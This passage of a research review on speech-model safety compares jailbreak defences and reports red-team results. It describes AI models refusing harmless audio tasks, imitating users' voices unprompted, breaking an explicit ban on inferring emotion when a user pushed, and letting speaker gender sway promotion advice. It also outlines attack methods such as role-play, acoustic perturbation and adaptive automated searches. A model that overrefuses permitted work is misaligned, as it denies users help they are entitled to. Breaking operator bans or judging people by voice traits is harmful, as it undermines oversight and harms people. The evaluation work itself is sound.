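VoiceSHIELD stopped nearly all the attacks worded in standard jailbreak language, which resembles the instruction-override attempts in its training data. It barely reduced the acoustic attack's success rate, from 45.8% to 44.1%. Language may be one reason, since VoiceSHIELD was trained on English clips and about 86% of the acoustic recordings were in other languages. But language can't be the only reason, because VoiceSHIELD also stopped few of the signal versions, which were all in English.

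The guard also raised over-refusal by 9 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, far more than its makers' test on simpler harmless requests had suggested. Judging by the timing data, it blocked about 40 of the 200 requests when there was no attack. If about 15 of those 40 were harmless, as the over-refusal figures suggest, it caught only about a quarter of the plain harmful requests.

The safety prompt worked better against every attack except standard jailbreak language, but how much it increased over-refusal varied widely between models. For MiDashengLM, average attack success fell from 32.0% to 10.7%, while over-refusal rose from 5% to 14%. For Voxtral-Small, average attack success fell from 54.0% to 17.2%, but over-refusal rose from 1% to 51%. The prompt also seemed to make some attacks more successful. Success with buried requests rose from 39% to 50% on Voxtral-Small, and success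 with acoustic versions rose from 12% to 22% on MOSS-Audio-4B.

Feng and colleagues didn't test the prompt and the guard together. If the guard stopped the same share of the remaining harmful answers as it did without the prompt, average attack success would fall from 6.4% to about 4%. By the same reasoning, over-refusal would rise to about 55%.

Role-play is the better choice for an attacker with little time. It worked on 37.6% of requests and took about 12 seconds each, while the acoustic attack worked on 45.8% but took 75 seconds. More than half of that time went on synthesizing recordings, which an attacker could reuse against other models. With the guard in place, the acoustic attack has a much larger advantage, succeeding on 44.1% of requests compared with 16.2% for role-play.

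### Published defences retested on Qwen2-Audio

AEGIS compared its method with six others on Qwen2-Audio, using three sets of jailbreaks. AJailBench consists of text jailbreaks read aloud, JALMBench includes reworded and multilingual requests, and the third set contains conversations between several speakers. Llama Guard 3 judged whether answers were unsafe. Over-refusal is the percentage-point change from 36.8% on a spoken version of XSTest.

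| Defence | What it does | AJailBench, unsafe (%) | JALMBench, unsafe (%) | Conversations, unsafe (%) | Change in over-refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | |
| Reshaping Representation Space | Fine-tunes the backbone | 11.6 | 26.3 | 38.7 | +11.3 |
| ALMGuard | Adds a fixed signal to the input | 13.1 | 22.7 | 43.6 | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | Adds a refusal vector | 4.4 | 6.1 | 26.9 | +41.6 |
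| OmniSteer | Adjusts steering for each request | 12.2 | 17.0 | 43.0 | +0.8 |
| Transcription first | Uses Whisper before the model | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | +1.4 |
| Defensive prompt | Adds a safety instruction | 9.7 | 27.0 | 33.9 | +12.0 |
| AEGIS | Switches on safety layers when risk is high | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |

Each set contains roughly 950 to 1,500 recordings, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. Four defences raised the unsafe rate on JALMBench by 6 to 14 points, which is too much to attribute to chance.

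Transcription had the most uneven results. It nearly eliminated unsafe answers to the conversations but almost doubled them on JALMBench. A transcript gives the backbone the request in writing, the form in which it learned to refuse, but it may also help the model understand requests it would otherwise mishear. The study didn't test either explanation.

The defensive prompt also did worse here than in Feng and colleagues' study, which used a differently worded prompt and ten models that didn't include Qwen2-Audio. Another safety instruction reduced harmful answers in JALMBench's own tests. Results for one prompt on one model are therefore weak evidence about prompts in general.

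### How fair was the retest?

The AEGIS researchers had an interest in showing that their method worked best. They chose the benchmarks and the judge, and they retrained the four published defences on AEGIS's training data. They don't describe how they tuned those defences, so poor results may partly reflect poor tuning. OmniSteer, for example, had almost no effect on any measure. It may not work on this model, or the retrained version may have steered too weakly.

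In the original SARSteer paper, Lin and colleagues found that the defence cut the model's failure rate from 48.8% to 18.0% on 200 AJailBench recordings. The undefended model's failure rate differs almost fourfold between that paper and the retest, probably because they used different judges and instructions. But the relative reduction was 63% in the original and 65% in the retest, so the retest reproduced SARSteer's effect on safety.

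In a second retest of Reshaping Representation Space, Lin and colleagues trained with it on 100 of their own samples, and the rate on AJailBench rose from 48.8% to 54.0%. They suggest that the method needs more data. Neither retest used the developers' matched pairs, and the developers had warned that jailbreaks might bypass the method. The retests show that the method is fragile outside its original setting, but they don't contradict its results on plain requests.

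In tests by Jin and colleagues, ALMGuard stopped most attacks that used optimised sounds but few that used persuasive rewording. The AEGIS paper describes its benchmarks as including disturbed signals, but the AJailBench subset it used appears to be the original, unedited readings. If so, the paper's comparison mostly left out the attacks that ALMGuard handles best.

The researchers tested AEGIS on each of the three benchmarks after training it on just the other two. Its very low unsafe rates depend mainly on whether its risk score flags the test recordings as risky. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the same data was about as safe, so AEGIS's clearest advantage is fewer wrongful refusals.

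### Attackers who know the defence

Neither comparison included adaptive attacks. In their repeated attacks, Feng and colleagues try many random versions of a recording, but they don't use knowledge of the guard or the prompt to choose them.

Evidence from text models suggests that this omission matters. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against hidden instructions in documents. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used automated methods that proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. With no tight limit on computing power, these attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

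The defences that failed included several kinds that developers also use for speech. Attacks on two prompt-based defences succeeded more than 95% of the time, up from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks. A model trained to resist jailbreaks failed every time. Three of four guard models failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider guards useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

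A defence that withstands an adaptive automated attack may still fail against people. On a selected group of tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a competition with more than 500 people collectively succeeded every time.

These exact rates may not apply to speech. An attacker using sound has to produce a recording that the model still understands, but can change the voice and the waveform as well as the words. The little evidence from audio models, such as the adaptive attacks on ALMGuard and on added-noise defences, suggests a similar pattern.

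### Synthetic voices, small samples and judges

Both comparisons relied mainly on synthetic speech. Song and colleagues used 118 synthetic voices for AJailBench, and Peng and colleagues used a speech synthesizer's default settings for JALMBench's basic recordings. Kang and colleagues argue that reading text prompts aloud tests little more than transcript moderation.

Feng and colleagues gave all ten models the same 100 requests. That is a small sample for judging individual models, and the combined results don't amount to a test on 1,000 independent requests. Some of their figures are also visibly noisy. MOSS-Audio-8B's rate under the acoustic attack rose from 59% to 61% with the guard in place, although a guard that only blocks requests can't make a model answer more of them.

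Results also vary between repeated runs. When Lin and colleagues tested undefended Qwen2-Audio on 200 AJailBench recordings with five random seeds, the attack success rate ranged from 43.5% to 49.0%. In another of their tests, which varied accent, emphasis and emotion, SARSteer reduced successful attacks from three in 200 to one, but these numbers are too small to show whether the defence helped.

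Judges make errors that can affect some defences more than others. Lin and colleagues' judge, for example, would penalise a defence that made the model explain its refusals. Feng and colleagues checked their judge against human labels, but the AEGIS paper reports no such check. The AEGIS paper also counted wrongful refusals by searching for set phrases, which misses refusals that are worded differently. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attack can fool the judge as well as the model, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

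Neither study tested a closed voice product. Such products may combine a trained model with guards, account limits and human review, and their makers can change any of these without notice. We therefore can't use the results for open models to estimate how often a deployed assistant would fail.

### A test that would separate robustness from familiarity

In a fairer test, developers would tune their defences on the same practice data, and an independent team would then test a fixed version of each on attacks and speakers that nobody had used in training. The team would also test ordinary fine-tuning and a simple safety prompt for comparison. It would adjust each defence to add the same amount of over-refusal, for example five percentage points. Otherwise, a method such as SARSteer can look safer partly because it refuses more of everything.

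Each attack should also have a matching harmless request. If a harmful request comes inside a role-play in accented German, a harmless request on the same subject should use the same role-play and voice. Suppose a defence blocks 99% of harmful role-plays and only 4% of plain harmless questions, but also blocks 70% of harmless role-plays. That defence has mostly learned to recognise role-play. Feng and colleagues and the AEGIS researchers measured over-refusal only on plain questions, so their tests would not detect this problem.

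The recordings should come from many people with a range of accents, using ordinary microphones. About 600 harmful requests per defence would usually be enough to distinguish a 2% attack success rate from a 5% one. People should check a sample of the judge's decisions for every defence, because the judge may make different errors on different styles of answer.

The last stage would give attackers a full description of each defence and the same time, computing power and number of attempts to break it. Some would use automated methods and others would work by hand. The team would report how the success rate grows with the number of attempts, and run the same attacks on the undefended model. If a defence let through 1% of the fixed attacks but 60% of the adaptive ones, the 1% would mainly show that the defence recognised familiar attacks.

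## Refusing to imitate voices or identify speakers

A speech-native model can cause harm even when the words of a request are innocent. Reading a message in someone else's voice may help a fraudster impersonate that person, and naming the speaker in a recording may reveal a stranger's identity. The model may also guess a speaker's ethnicity or health, and people could act on the guess whether or not it is right. The backbone's text training doesn't prepare the model for these requests, because that training contains no audio. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) was the first detailed account of how a developer tried to prevent these harms.

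### Keeping a model to approved voices

GPT-4o can generate a voice from a short sample. OpenAI uses both training and a filter to restrict it to preset voices created with voice actors. During training, the system message contained a sample of the voice to use, and every example answer was in that voice. The model therefore learned to keep its assigned voice whatever the user sounded like.

The filter is a separate classifier that compares the model's speech with the chosen preset voice while the model is speaking. If the two don't match, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation. As with other checks on speech in progress, a user might hear a fragment before the block.

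Training alone did not stop GPT-4o from imitating users' voices. In rare cases during testing, it did so without being asked, in one case after noisy input. OpenAI doesn't explain the cause, but a model that works by continuing a sequence of sounds has the user's voice in that sequence. If it misidentifies whose turn it is, it may generate the user's next sentence in the user's voice.

OpenAI reports that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests. The tests included other preset voices, recordings of people, and clips in which the model used a voice from the prompt. The card doesn't give the number of samples. If there were 300, a true miss rate of up to 1% would still be plausible.

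### How a precise classifier can interrupt many conversations

The card gives the classifier's recall, the share of wrong voices it catches, as 100% in English and in other languages. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 96% in English and 95% in other languages. A precision of 96% doesn't mean that the classifier interrupts 4% of normal conversations. If π is the share of conversations with a wrong voice and f is the share of normal conversations that set off an alarm, then at 100% recall

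$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 500 of 1,000 test conversations contained a wrong voice. The classifier flags all 500, and a precision of 96% implies about 21 false alarms among the 500 normal conversations, a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. If only 100 in a million real conversations contained a wrong voice, the classifier would catch those 100 at the same false-alarm rate but also interrupt about 42,000 normal conversations, so only about one alarm in 400 would be correct.

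The card doesn't say what share of the test conversations contained a wrong voice, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Test conversations with a wrong voice | Normal English conversations interrupted, per million | Normal non-English conversations interrupted, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41,700 | 52,600 |
| 10% | 4,600 | 5,800 |
| 0.01%, as in the assumed real use | 4 | 5 |

OpenAI acknowledges that the system disconnects more non-English conversations than may be necessary. The one-point difference in precision seems too small to explain why this problem is more noticeable in other languages, so the two test sets may have contained different shares of wrong voices.

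### Moshi's voice without a filter

The developers of the full-duplex model Moshi measured how well training alone kept its voice stable. In *Moshi* (2024), they generated 100 hours of conversation between the model and a second synthetic speaker. A speaker-verification model converted each segment of Moshi's speech to a vector e, and they counted the segment as consistent if

$$\cos(e, e_{\text{Moshi}}) > \cos(e, e_{\text{other}})$$

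where the other two vectors come from each speaker's first segment. Moshi's voice was closer to its own first segment in 10,249 cases (98.7%) and closer to the other speaker's in 133 (1.3%). The share of consistent segments was 98.4% at 20 to 25 seconds into the conversation and 99.3% at 40 to 45 seconds, so the voice didn't drift over that period. The developers conclude that using one consistent voice in instruction tuning is enough.

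That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A segment with a similarity of 0.45 to Moshi's voice and 0.40 to the other speaker's would count as consistent, even though it resembled neither closely. Some of the 133 failures may also be errors by the verification model. If all 133 were real failures and independent, a conversation with 20 segments would have a 23% chance of containing at least one. These figures describe a model without a filter, while OpenAI's describe the filter, so comparing them doesn't show which system imitates users less often. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026) notes that there is no standard test for a synthetic voice that changes partway through an utterance.

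### Requests to copy a voice

Neither measurement shows whether a user could persuade the model to imitate someone. Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover speaker identification and trait inference much better than deliberate imitation. The closest evidence is in *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o on a large collection of audio tasks. The model often refused to separate overlapping speakers into individual recordings, which would have required it to reproduce their voices. It also refused to turn a musical score into singing. The researchers attribute both refusals to limits on copyrighted material and on voices other than the presets. They didn't try to get around the refusals.

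A refusal by a conversational model also does little to stop someone who can use a dedicated cloning tool. Such tools rely on consent checks instead. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish speech system that requires users to state that they have the speaker's consent. For professional clones, the speaker must also read a text live so that the system can compare the voices. Instant clones have no live check, so a user can bypass the safeguard by lying about consent.

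Watermarks could help people recognise a copied voice, but they can be fragile. Moshi's developers added an inaudible mark to ten-second clips, and a detector gave them an average score of 0.9999 out of 1. After compression with Moshi's own codec, the score fell to 0.08, about the same as for unmarked speech.

### Naming a speaker

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to name someone from their voice, but to answer if the recording's words identify the speaker. It also made an exception for famous quotations. If someone recites "four score and seven years ago", the model should name Abraham Lincoln, since the answer depends on the words, not the reciter. The model should refuse to name a celebrity from a recording of them saying an ordinary sentence.

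Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one, and correct answers to permitted requests rose from 70% to 83%. The model had therefore become better at telling the two kinds of request apart, not just more likely to refuse, though it still failed to answer 17% of permitted requests.

The 98% did not hold when researchers changed the instructions. In *The Model Hears You*, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on recordings of 12 public figures from videos published after its training cutoff. They removed clips in which the model could identify the speaker from a transcript, then tried five reworded system prompts and took the most common answer. Refusal rates ranged from 1.5% to 16.1% and averaged about 6% across the 12 people.

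The model's accuracy varied much more. When it answered, it named Donald Trump correctly every time, Kamala Harris 72.1% of the time, and the poet Ocean Vuong 11.5% of the time. The average across the 12 people was about 51%. The transcript check makes it unlikely that the model identified speakers from their words alone, although it may have combined the subject with the voice. The test doesn't show how often the model could identify private individuals, whose voices are much rarer in training data.

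Misidentifying a speaker can also do harm. *Omni-DeepSearch* (2026), a benchmark that includes questions about who is speaking, describes a recording of the actor Tommy Wiseau talking about someone's recovery from cancer. The tested model confidently attributed the "distinct voice" to Hugh Jackman, apparently because Jackman has spoken publicly about having skin cancer.

### Inconsistent refusals on harmless tasks

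Small differences between tests can change whether GPT-4o refuses a task, even when nobody is trying to get around its training. Lin and colleagues gave it two versions of a task that asked whether two clips came from the same speaker. It tended to refuse one version and answer the other. They suspect the wording of the instructions was the cause, but the recordings also differed, so audio quality may have played a part.

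*SEA-SpeechBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same skill in six languages. GPT-4o refused 89.5% of the questions and answered the rest correctly. Liao and colleagues suggest that the refusals come from a policy against speaker identification, although the model may also have answered only the easy cases. Comparing two clips doesn't reveal anyone's name, but it could help someone track a person across recordings.

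Other refusals protect nobody. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o declined to count the speakers in a recording. It also declined almost every request to say whether a singing voice was machine-made, a question someone might ask to expose an imitation. *HalluAudio* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o was asked what the woman in a recording said. No woman was speaking, but GPT-4o replied that it couldn't identify specific speakers.

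An assistant in a group conversation may need to match voices to names that people have given it. *MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of three people had made a particular remark. GPT-Realtime answered correctly 16.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Live 5.8%, both below the 33.3% expected from guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which doesn't respond in real time, scored 78.3%. The study doesn't separate refusals from mistakes, so it is unclear whether safety training contributed to the low scores.

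*VoxPrivacy* (2026) points out that a shared assistant may need to recognise voices to protect its users' secrets, and VoxSafeBench tested this with impostors. Recognising voices also gives attackers a new target. Luo and colleagues describe tests in which open models were highly vulnerable to cloned voices.

### Which traits can a voice reveal?

OpenAI divides questions about a speaker's traits into two groups. The model should refuse to guess traits that OpenAI considers impossible to determine from audio alone, such as race, religion, intelligence, occupation or criminal history. It should answer cautiously about traits a listener could plausibly hear, such as an accent, for example by saying that the speaker sounds British. Correct behaviour across both groups rose from 60% to 84% after training. The combined figure doesn't show whether the remaining errors were mostly forbidden guesses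 or needless refusals.

The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. OpenAI groups nationality with accent, but someone with a British accent may not be British. Neither group's examples include health, which is hard to place because only some illnesses affect the voice.

*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models about eight traits, using 22,064 recordings of real people. The table shows how often the models refused and the highest accuracy any model achieved.

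| Trait | GPT-4o-Audio refused (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro refused (%) | Nine models classed as open, average refused (%) | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 100.0 | 0.8 | 11.5 | 43.8 |
| Income | 94.2 | 46.3 | 20.1 | 61.2 |
| Education | 65.0 | 29.2 | 5.3 | 58.3 |
| Gender | 63.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 96.4 |
| Accent | 54.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 54.1 |
| Social stratum | 49.3 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 47.2 |
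| Age | 25.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 50.3 |
| Health | 20.2 | 1.2 | 10.2 | 49.6 |

GPT-4o-Audio refused more than half of the questions about accent, even though OpenAI says it should answer them, but only a fifth of those about health. Most models' accuracy on health was between 43% and 50%, which would be no better than guessing if each question had two options. A confident wrong answer about someone's health could still mislead an employer or an insurer. The table doesn't cover ethnicity, but *AudioTrust* (2025) reports that Qwen2-Audio rarely refused questions about it.

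Wang and colleagues also tested a prompt telling six of the models not to infer personal attributes. Refusals rose from 27.8% to 99.9% for income and from 15.0% to 43.7% for health, but stayed at 0.9% for gender. The models may treat gender as an ordinary fact about a recording. The experiment included only questions about personal attributes, so it doesn't show whether the prompt made models refuse other questions about audio.

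A model can also break an explicit ban when a user pushes for an answer. He et al. told GPT-4o in its system prompt to refuse to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, where the EU's AI Act prohibits most such uses. The user's message then described a law office and insisted on an answer. The model always refused when it received only a transcript, but with audio it refused for 43.1% of the 174 clips. When it answered, it had to choose between happy and angry, and it correctly labelled 84.6% of the happy clips but only 48.3% of the angry ones.

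### Judgements that nobody asked for

Refusal training can't help when a model uses a speaker's trait without mentioning it. He et al. had 43 synthetic voices say the same sentence about being a great construction worker, then asked GPT-4o whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 13 of 20 male voices and 8 of 23 female ones. For a job selling makeup, it recommended 9 of the male voices and 6 of the female ones. The samples are small, and some variations of the test showed less bias or none, but the model didn't have to state the speaker's gender for it to affect the decision.

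He and colleagues recommend giving a model access to the voice only when its task requires it. A promotion tool could use a cascade, so that its text model would receive the same sentence from all 43 speakers. That would also prevent the text model from recognising anyone by voice, although the words might still identify them. However, a cascade would also remove cues that matter for safety, such as a child's voice. GPT-4o-Audio ignored that cue in VoxSafeBench. The model's training to avoid guessing personal traits may have contributed, but nobody appears to have tested this.

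## What makers of voice assistants have disclosed

OpenAI has published safety results for two generations of ChatGPT's voice assistant, based on GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-Live-1 in 2026. GPT-4o refused harmful requests about as reliably in speech as in text. GPT-Live-1 did much better than its predecessor on most of the difficult spoken prompts, but OpenAI doesn't report how often it refuses harmless requests. Comparing OpenAI's disclosures with those of Google, Amazon or the makers of open models would require their documents too.

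### GPT-4o's refusals in text and speech

To test GPT-4o, OpenAI converted its existing text safety tests to speech with Voice Engine, its own synthesizer. A classifier built for text then scored transcripts of the spoken answers. The PDF and web versions of the model's system card, both dated 8 August 2024, give conflicting results. The table shows these results converted to failure rates.

| Where the figures appear | Unsafe answers, typed (%) | Unsafe answers, spoken (%) | Over-refusal, typed (%) | Over-refusal, spoken (%) |
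|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text of the PDF | 5 | 7 | 19 | 18 |
| Appendix of the PDF, and web version | 1 | 0 | 11 | 9 |

Speech looks slightly less safe than text in the first set and slightly safer in the second. OpenAI doesn't explain the conflict or give the number of prompts, so it is unclear which is safer. But speech and text differ by no more than two percentage points on either measure in both sets. Independent tests also found that GPT-4o's audio model refused most plain spoken requests. Its over-refusal rate is less certain, because one of the two figures for speech is twice the other.

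OpenAI concludes that GPT-4o's text refusal training carried over to speech. The results are consistent with this, but they don't establish the cause. OpenAI also trained the model on audio after pre-training, and it doesn't specify in the system card whether that data included ordinary harmful requests paired with refusals. If it did, some of the refusals may have come from those spoken examples. A comparison with a version trained to refuse only in text would separate the two effects.

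OpenAI acknowledges several limits of text tests converted to speech. Equations and code are awkward to read aloud, so its researchers left out or rewrote prompts that contained them. The speech synthesizer may cause some of the model's failures. OpenAI also notes that synthetic recordings may not represent real use, and that a transcript of the answer omits any strange sounds the model made.

### Accents, noise and interruptions

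OpenAI trained GPT-4o on diverse voices so that its behaviour wouldn't depend on who was speaking. To check this, it compared three of its official voices with 27 voices based on samples from speakers in many countries. It found no difference in safety behaviour. The published chart compares scores by type of voice, so if it averages over the 27 voices, a problem with one accent might not show. All the speech was in English, and OpenAI recommends that future tests cover accents in other languages.

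OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that low-quality recordings, background noise and echoes made GPT-4o less safe. Interrupting the model while it was speaking, deliberately or accidentally, had a similar effect. OpenAI listed these among the problems for which its safeguards were new or still in development, but gave no failure rates. Later studies measured large effects from reverberation and interruptions in some open models, though those measurements can't be applied to GPT-4o.

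### Testing by people outside OpenAI

More than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages, looked for failures in GPT-4o from March to June 2024. In the first phase, ten people tried early versions in single exchanges. In the second, 30 people tested a version with some safeguards, including in longer conversations. The last two phases each involved 65 people, and testers in the final phase spoke to the model in real time through the iPhone app.

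OpenAI's testers covered conditions that tests converted from text miss, such as long conversations and real microphones. OpenAI used some of their findings to build quantitative tests and others to generate synthetic data. One finding was that the classifier for unauthorised voices performed unevenly across languages. The system card gives no success rate for the testers' attacks, so readers can't tell how much effort a successful attack required.

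Testers also got the model to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories. Some worried that an emotional voice would make these more persuasive. OpenAI ran a study of political persuasion with more than 3,800 participants, in which conversations with the voice model shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person. Recorded clips from the model had 78% of the effect of human recordings. The study didn't compare the model's speech with its written answers, so it doesn't show whether speech makes the same falsehood more convincing.

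### Filters that read transcripts

OpenAI also added filters around GPT-4o. A moderation model, originally built for text, checks transcripts of the user's speech and the assistant's answer and can block the answer. This can work even if an attacker has disguised the request with an optimised sound, because the transcript of a harmful answer still contains harmful words.

OpenAI blocks erotic and violent speech by checking a transcript of what the user says for requests for such content, but says it didn't design this safeguard for non-verbal sounds such as screams or gunshots. Separate filters detect and block music. During a limited early release, OpenAI instructed the assistant not to sing at all.

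The card gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for transcript moderation. OpenAI published such figures only for the classifier that detects unauthorised voices. The results of the converted text tests don't provide these rates either, because the card doesn't specify whether the filters were active during them.

### Realtime models for developers

OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), which announced GPT-Realtime-2 in May, describes classifiers that monitor conversations and can stop those that break OpenAI's rules on harmful content. Developers who build voice products on OpenAI's models through the API can add their own checks, and must tell users that they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious.

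The announcement reports gains in reasoning and instruction following but gives no refusal rates, and it doesn't describe how OpenAI trained the model to refuse. A company choosing the model for a helpline would learn that filters exist, but not how often they miss harmful speech or cut off a harmless caller.

### GPT-Live-1's training and live checks

GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, are full-duplex models that became ChatGPT's default voice models in July 2026. To train them to respond safely, OpenAI used the same infrastructure it uses for its flagship models, according to its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). The card doesn't describe the training examples or specify how many were spoken.

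Both models can pass harder tasks to another model while they continue the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* gives GPT-5.5 as an example. The safety of that work depends on the second model's training. OpenAI ran its tests with this handoff enabled, as it is in the finished product, so a safe answer may reflect the second model's training as well as GPT-Live-1's.

OpenAI's system checks both sides of the conversation as it happens. If it detects possible harm, it can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, or show sources of support as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the conversation. A user may therefore hear part of a harmful answer before the system stops it. OpenAI doesn't disclose how fast the checks are, how often they raise false alarms, or whether they use transcripts or the audio itself.

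### Results on difficult spoken prompts

OpenAI tested the new models on two sets of prompts. The first came from recordings by users who had agreed to share them. For the second, OpenAI generated difficult requests from its safety policies and converted them to speech. The table gives scores as percentages, with the earlier Advanced Voice Mode model before the arrow and its successor after it. The card doesn't define the score exactly, but it appears to be the share of responses judged safe. "Emotional reliance" concerns users' emotional dependence on the assistant.

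| Category | GPT-Live-1, users' prompts | GPT-Live-1 mini, users' prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1 mini, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 96 → 97 | 97 → 95 | 76 → 97 | 85 → 95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 74 → 97 | 60 → 94 | 63 → 97 | 63 → 97 |
| Mental health | 90 → 90 | 78 → 84 | 57 → 84 | 47 → 81 |
| Personal data | 96 → 96 | 95 → 95 | 90 → 97 | 79 → 97 |
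| Emotional reliance | 88 → 82 | 78 → 78 | 72 → 91 | 72 → 89 |
| Self-harm | 89 → 96 | 81 → 92 | 72 → 98 | 71 → 96 |
| Hate | not reported | not reported | 87 → 100 | 82 → 98 |
| Gore | not reported | not reported | 61 → 97 | 80 → 96 |

The largest gain on users' prompts was for illicit behaviour, where GPT-Live-1 scored 97% and its predecessor 74%. OpenAI built each category of users' prompts around cases that the earlier models had handled poorly, which probably exaggerates such gains. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on ten of 100 prompts, but on different ones. If a test used only the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%. OpenAI's selection must have been much looser, since the earlier models scored as high as 97%, but it still favours the new ones.

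The choice of prompts also strongly affects the absolute scores. In the 2024 appendix, GPT-4o's voice mode scored 100% on spoken requests about illicit behaviour, both violent and non-violent. In the 2026 tests, Advanced Voice Mode scored 74% on users' prompts and 63% on synthetic ones. OpenAI may have changed the model between the tests, but the new tests were also designed to be difficult. OpenAI warns that the 2026 scores do not measure how often the models fail in normal use.

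On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored 19 points higher than its predecessor on synthetic prompts but 6 points lower on users' prompts. OpenAI describes the fall as not statistically significant. A fall of that size would normally be significant with 500 prompts, so this part of the test probably used fewer. OpenAI also cautions that strong results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to real conversations, which are often longer and more ambiguous, and where users may keep pushing for an unsafe answer.

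It is also unclear whether the model received the original audio or only transcripts in the test on users' prompts. OpenAI says it transcribed the recordings, generated the model's response and then scored it. If the model received only transcripts, the test measured its response to the way people phrase spoken requests, but not to their voices or background noise. The models did receive the synthetic prompts as audio.

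The card doesn't compare spoken prompts with typed ones. It also gives no over-refusal rate, so the higher scores could partly reflect a greater tendency to refuse in general. To rule this out, OpenAI would need to publish results on harmless questions about the same subjects, ideally from the same users.

### Testing without the filters

Internal and external testers also tried to get unsafe responses from the GPT-Live models with the surrounding filters switched off. This is a useful test of training because filters could otherwise block responses that the model should have refused to give. The testers began with a version that had no safety training, then ran two more rounds as OpenAI added safeguards. They covered childlike voices, scams, impersonation and altered audio, among other subjects.

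Because of the early tests, OpenAI concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also found that the models already followed its rules on voice cloning and impersonation. OpenAI concludes from later rounds that its safeguards were robust, but it doesn't give the number of testers or attempts, or any success rates. It also doesn't specify whether the altered audio included optimised signals or only ordinary noise.

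### Later versions and other developers' products

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that outside companies could use GPT-Live-1 through its API, with support for custom voices and telephone calls (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). An updated model, GPT-Live-1.1, reached paying ChatGPT users on 15 October and developers on 20 November, Beijing time, according to a Chinese technology news report, 凤凰网科技's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026).

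Developers using GPT-Live-1.1 can choose which model handles the harder tasks, so July's results for GPT-Live-1 in ChatGPT may not apply to their products. If a developer chooses a model that refuses less reliably than OpenAI's, the voice assistant could read out an answer that the ChatGPT version would have refused. The live checks might still catch it, but an outside company can't estimate how often without published error rates.

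OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1. The table below covers the GPT-4o and GPT-Live-1 cards and the announcement of GPT-Realtime-2. OpenAI may have done training or tests that these documents don't mention.

| Subject | GPT-4o card, 2024 | GPT-Realtime-2 announcement, May 2026 | GPT-Live-1 card, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse spoken requests | Described for speaker identification, personal traits and copyrighted audio; spoken data for other harmful requests not described | Not described | Safety training mentioned; spoken data not described |
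| Safety results for speech | Compared with text | None | Compared with earlier voice models |
| Over-refusal in speech | 9% or 18%, depending on the table | None | None |
| Accent tests | 27 English voices | None | None |
| Noisy or adversarial audio | Anecdotal evidence of weaker safety | None | Tested by red teamers; no figures |
| Filters | Transcript moderation; voice and music classifiers | Classifiers that can stop a session | Live checks on input and output |
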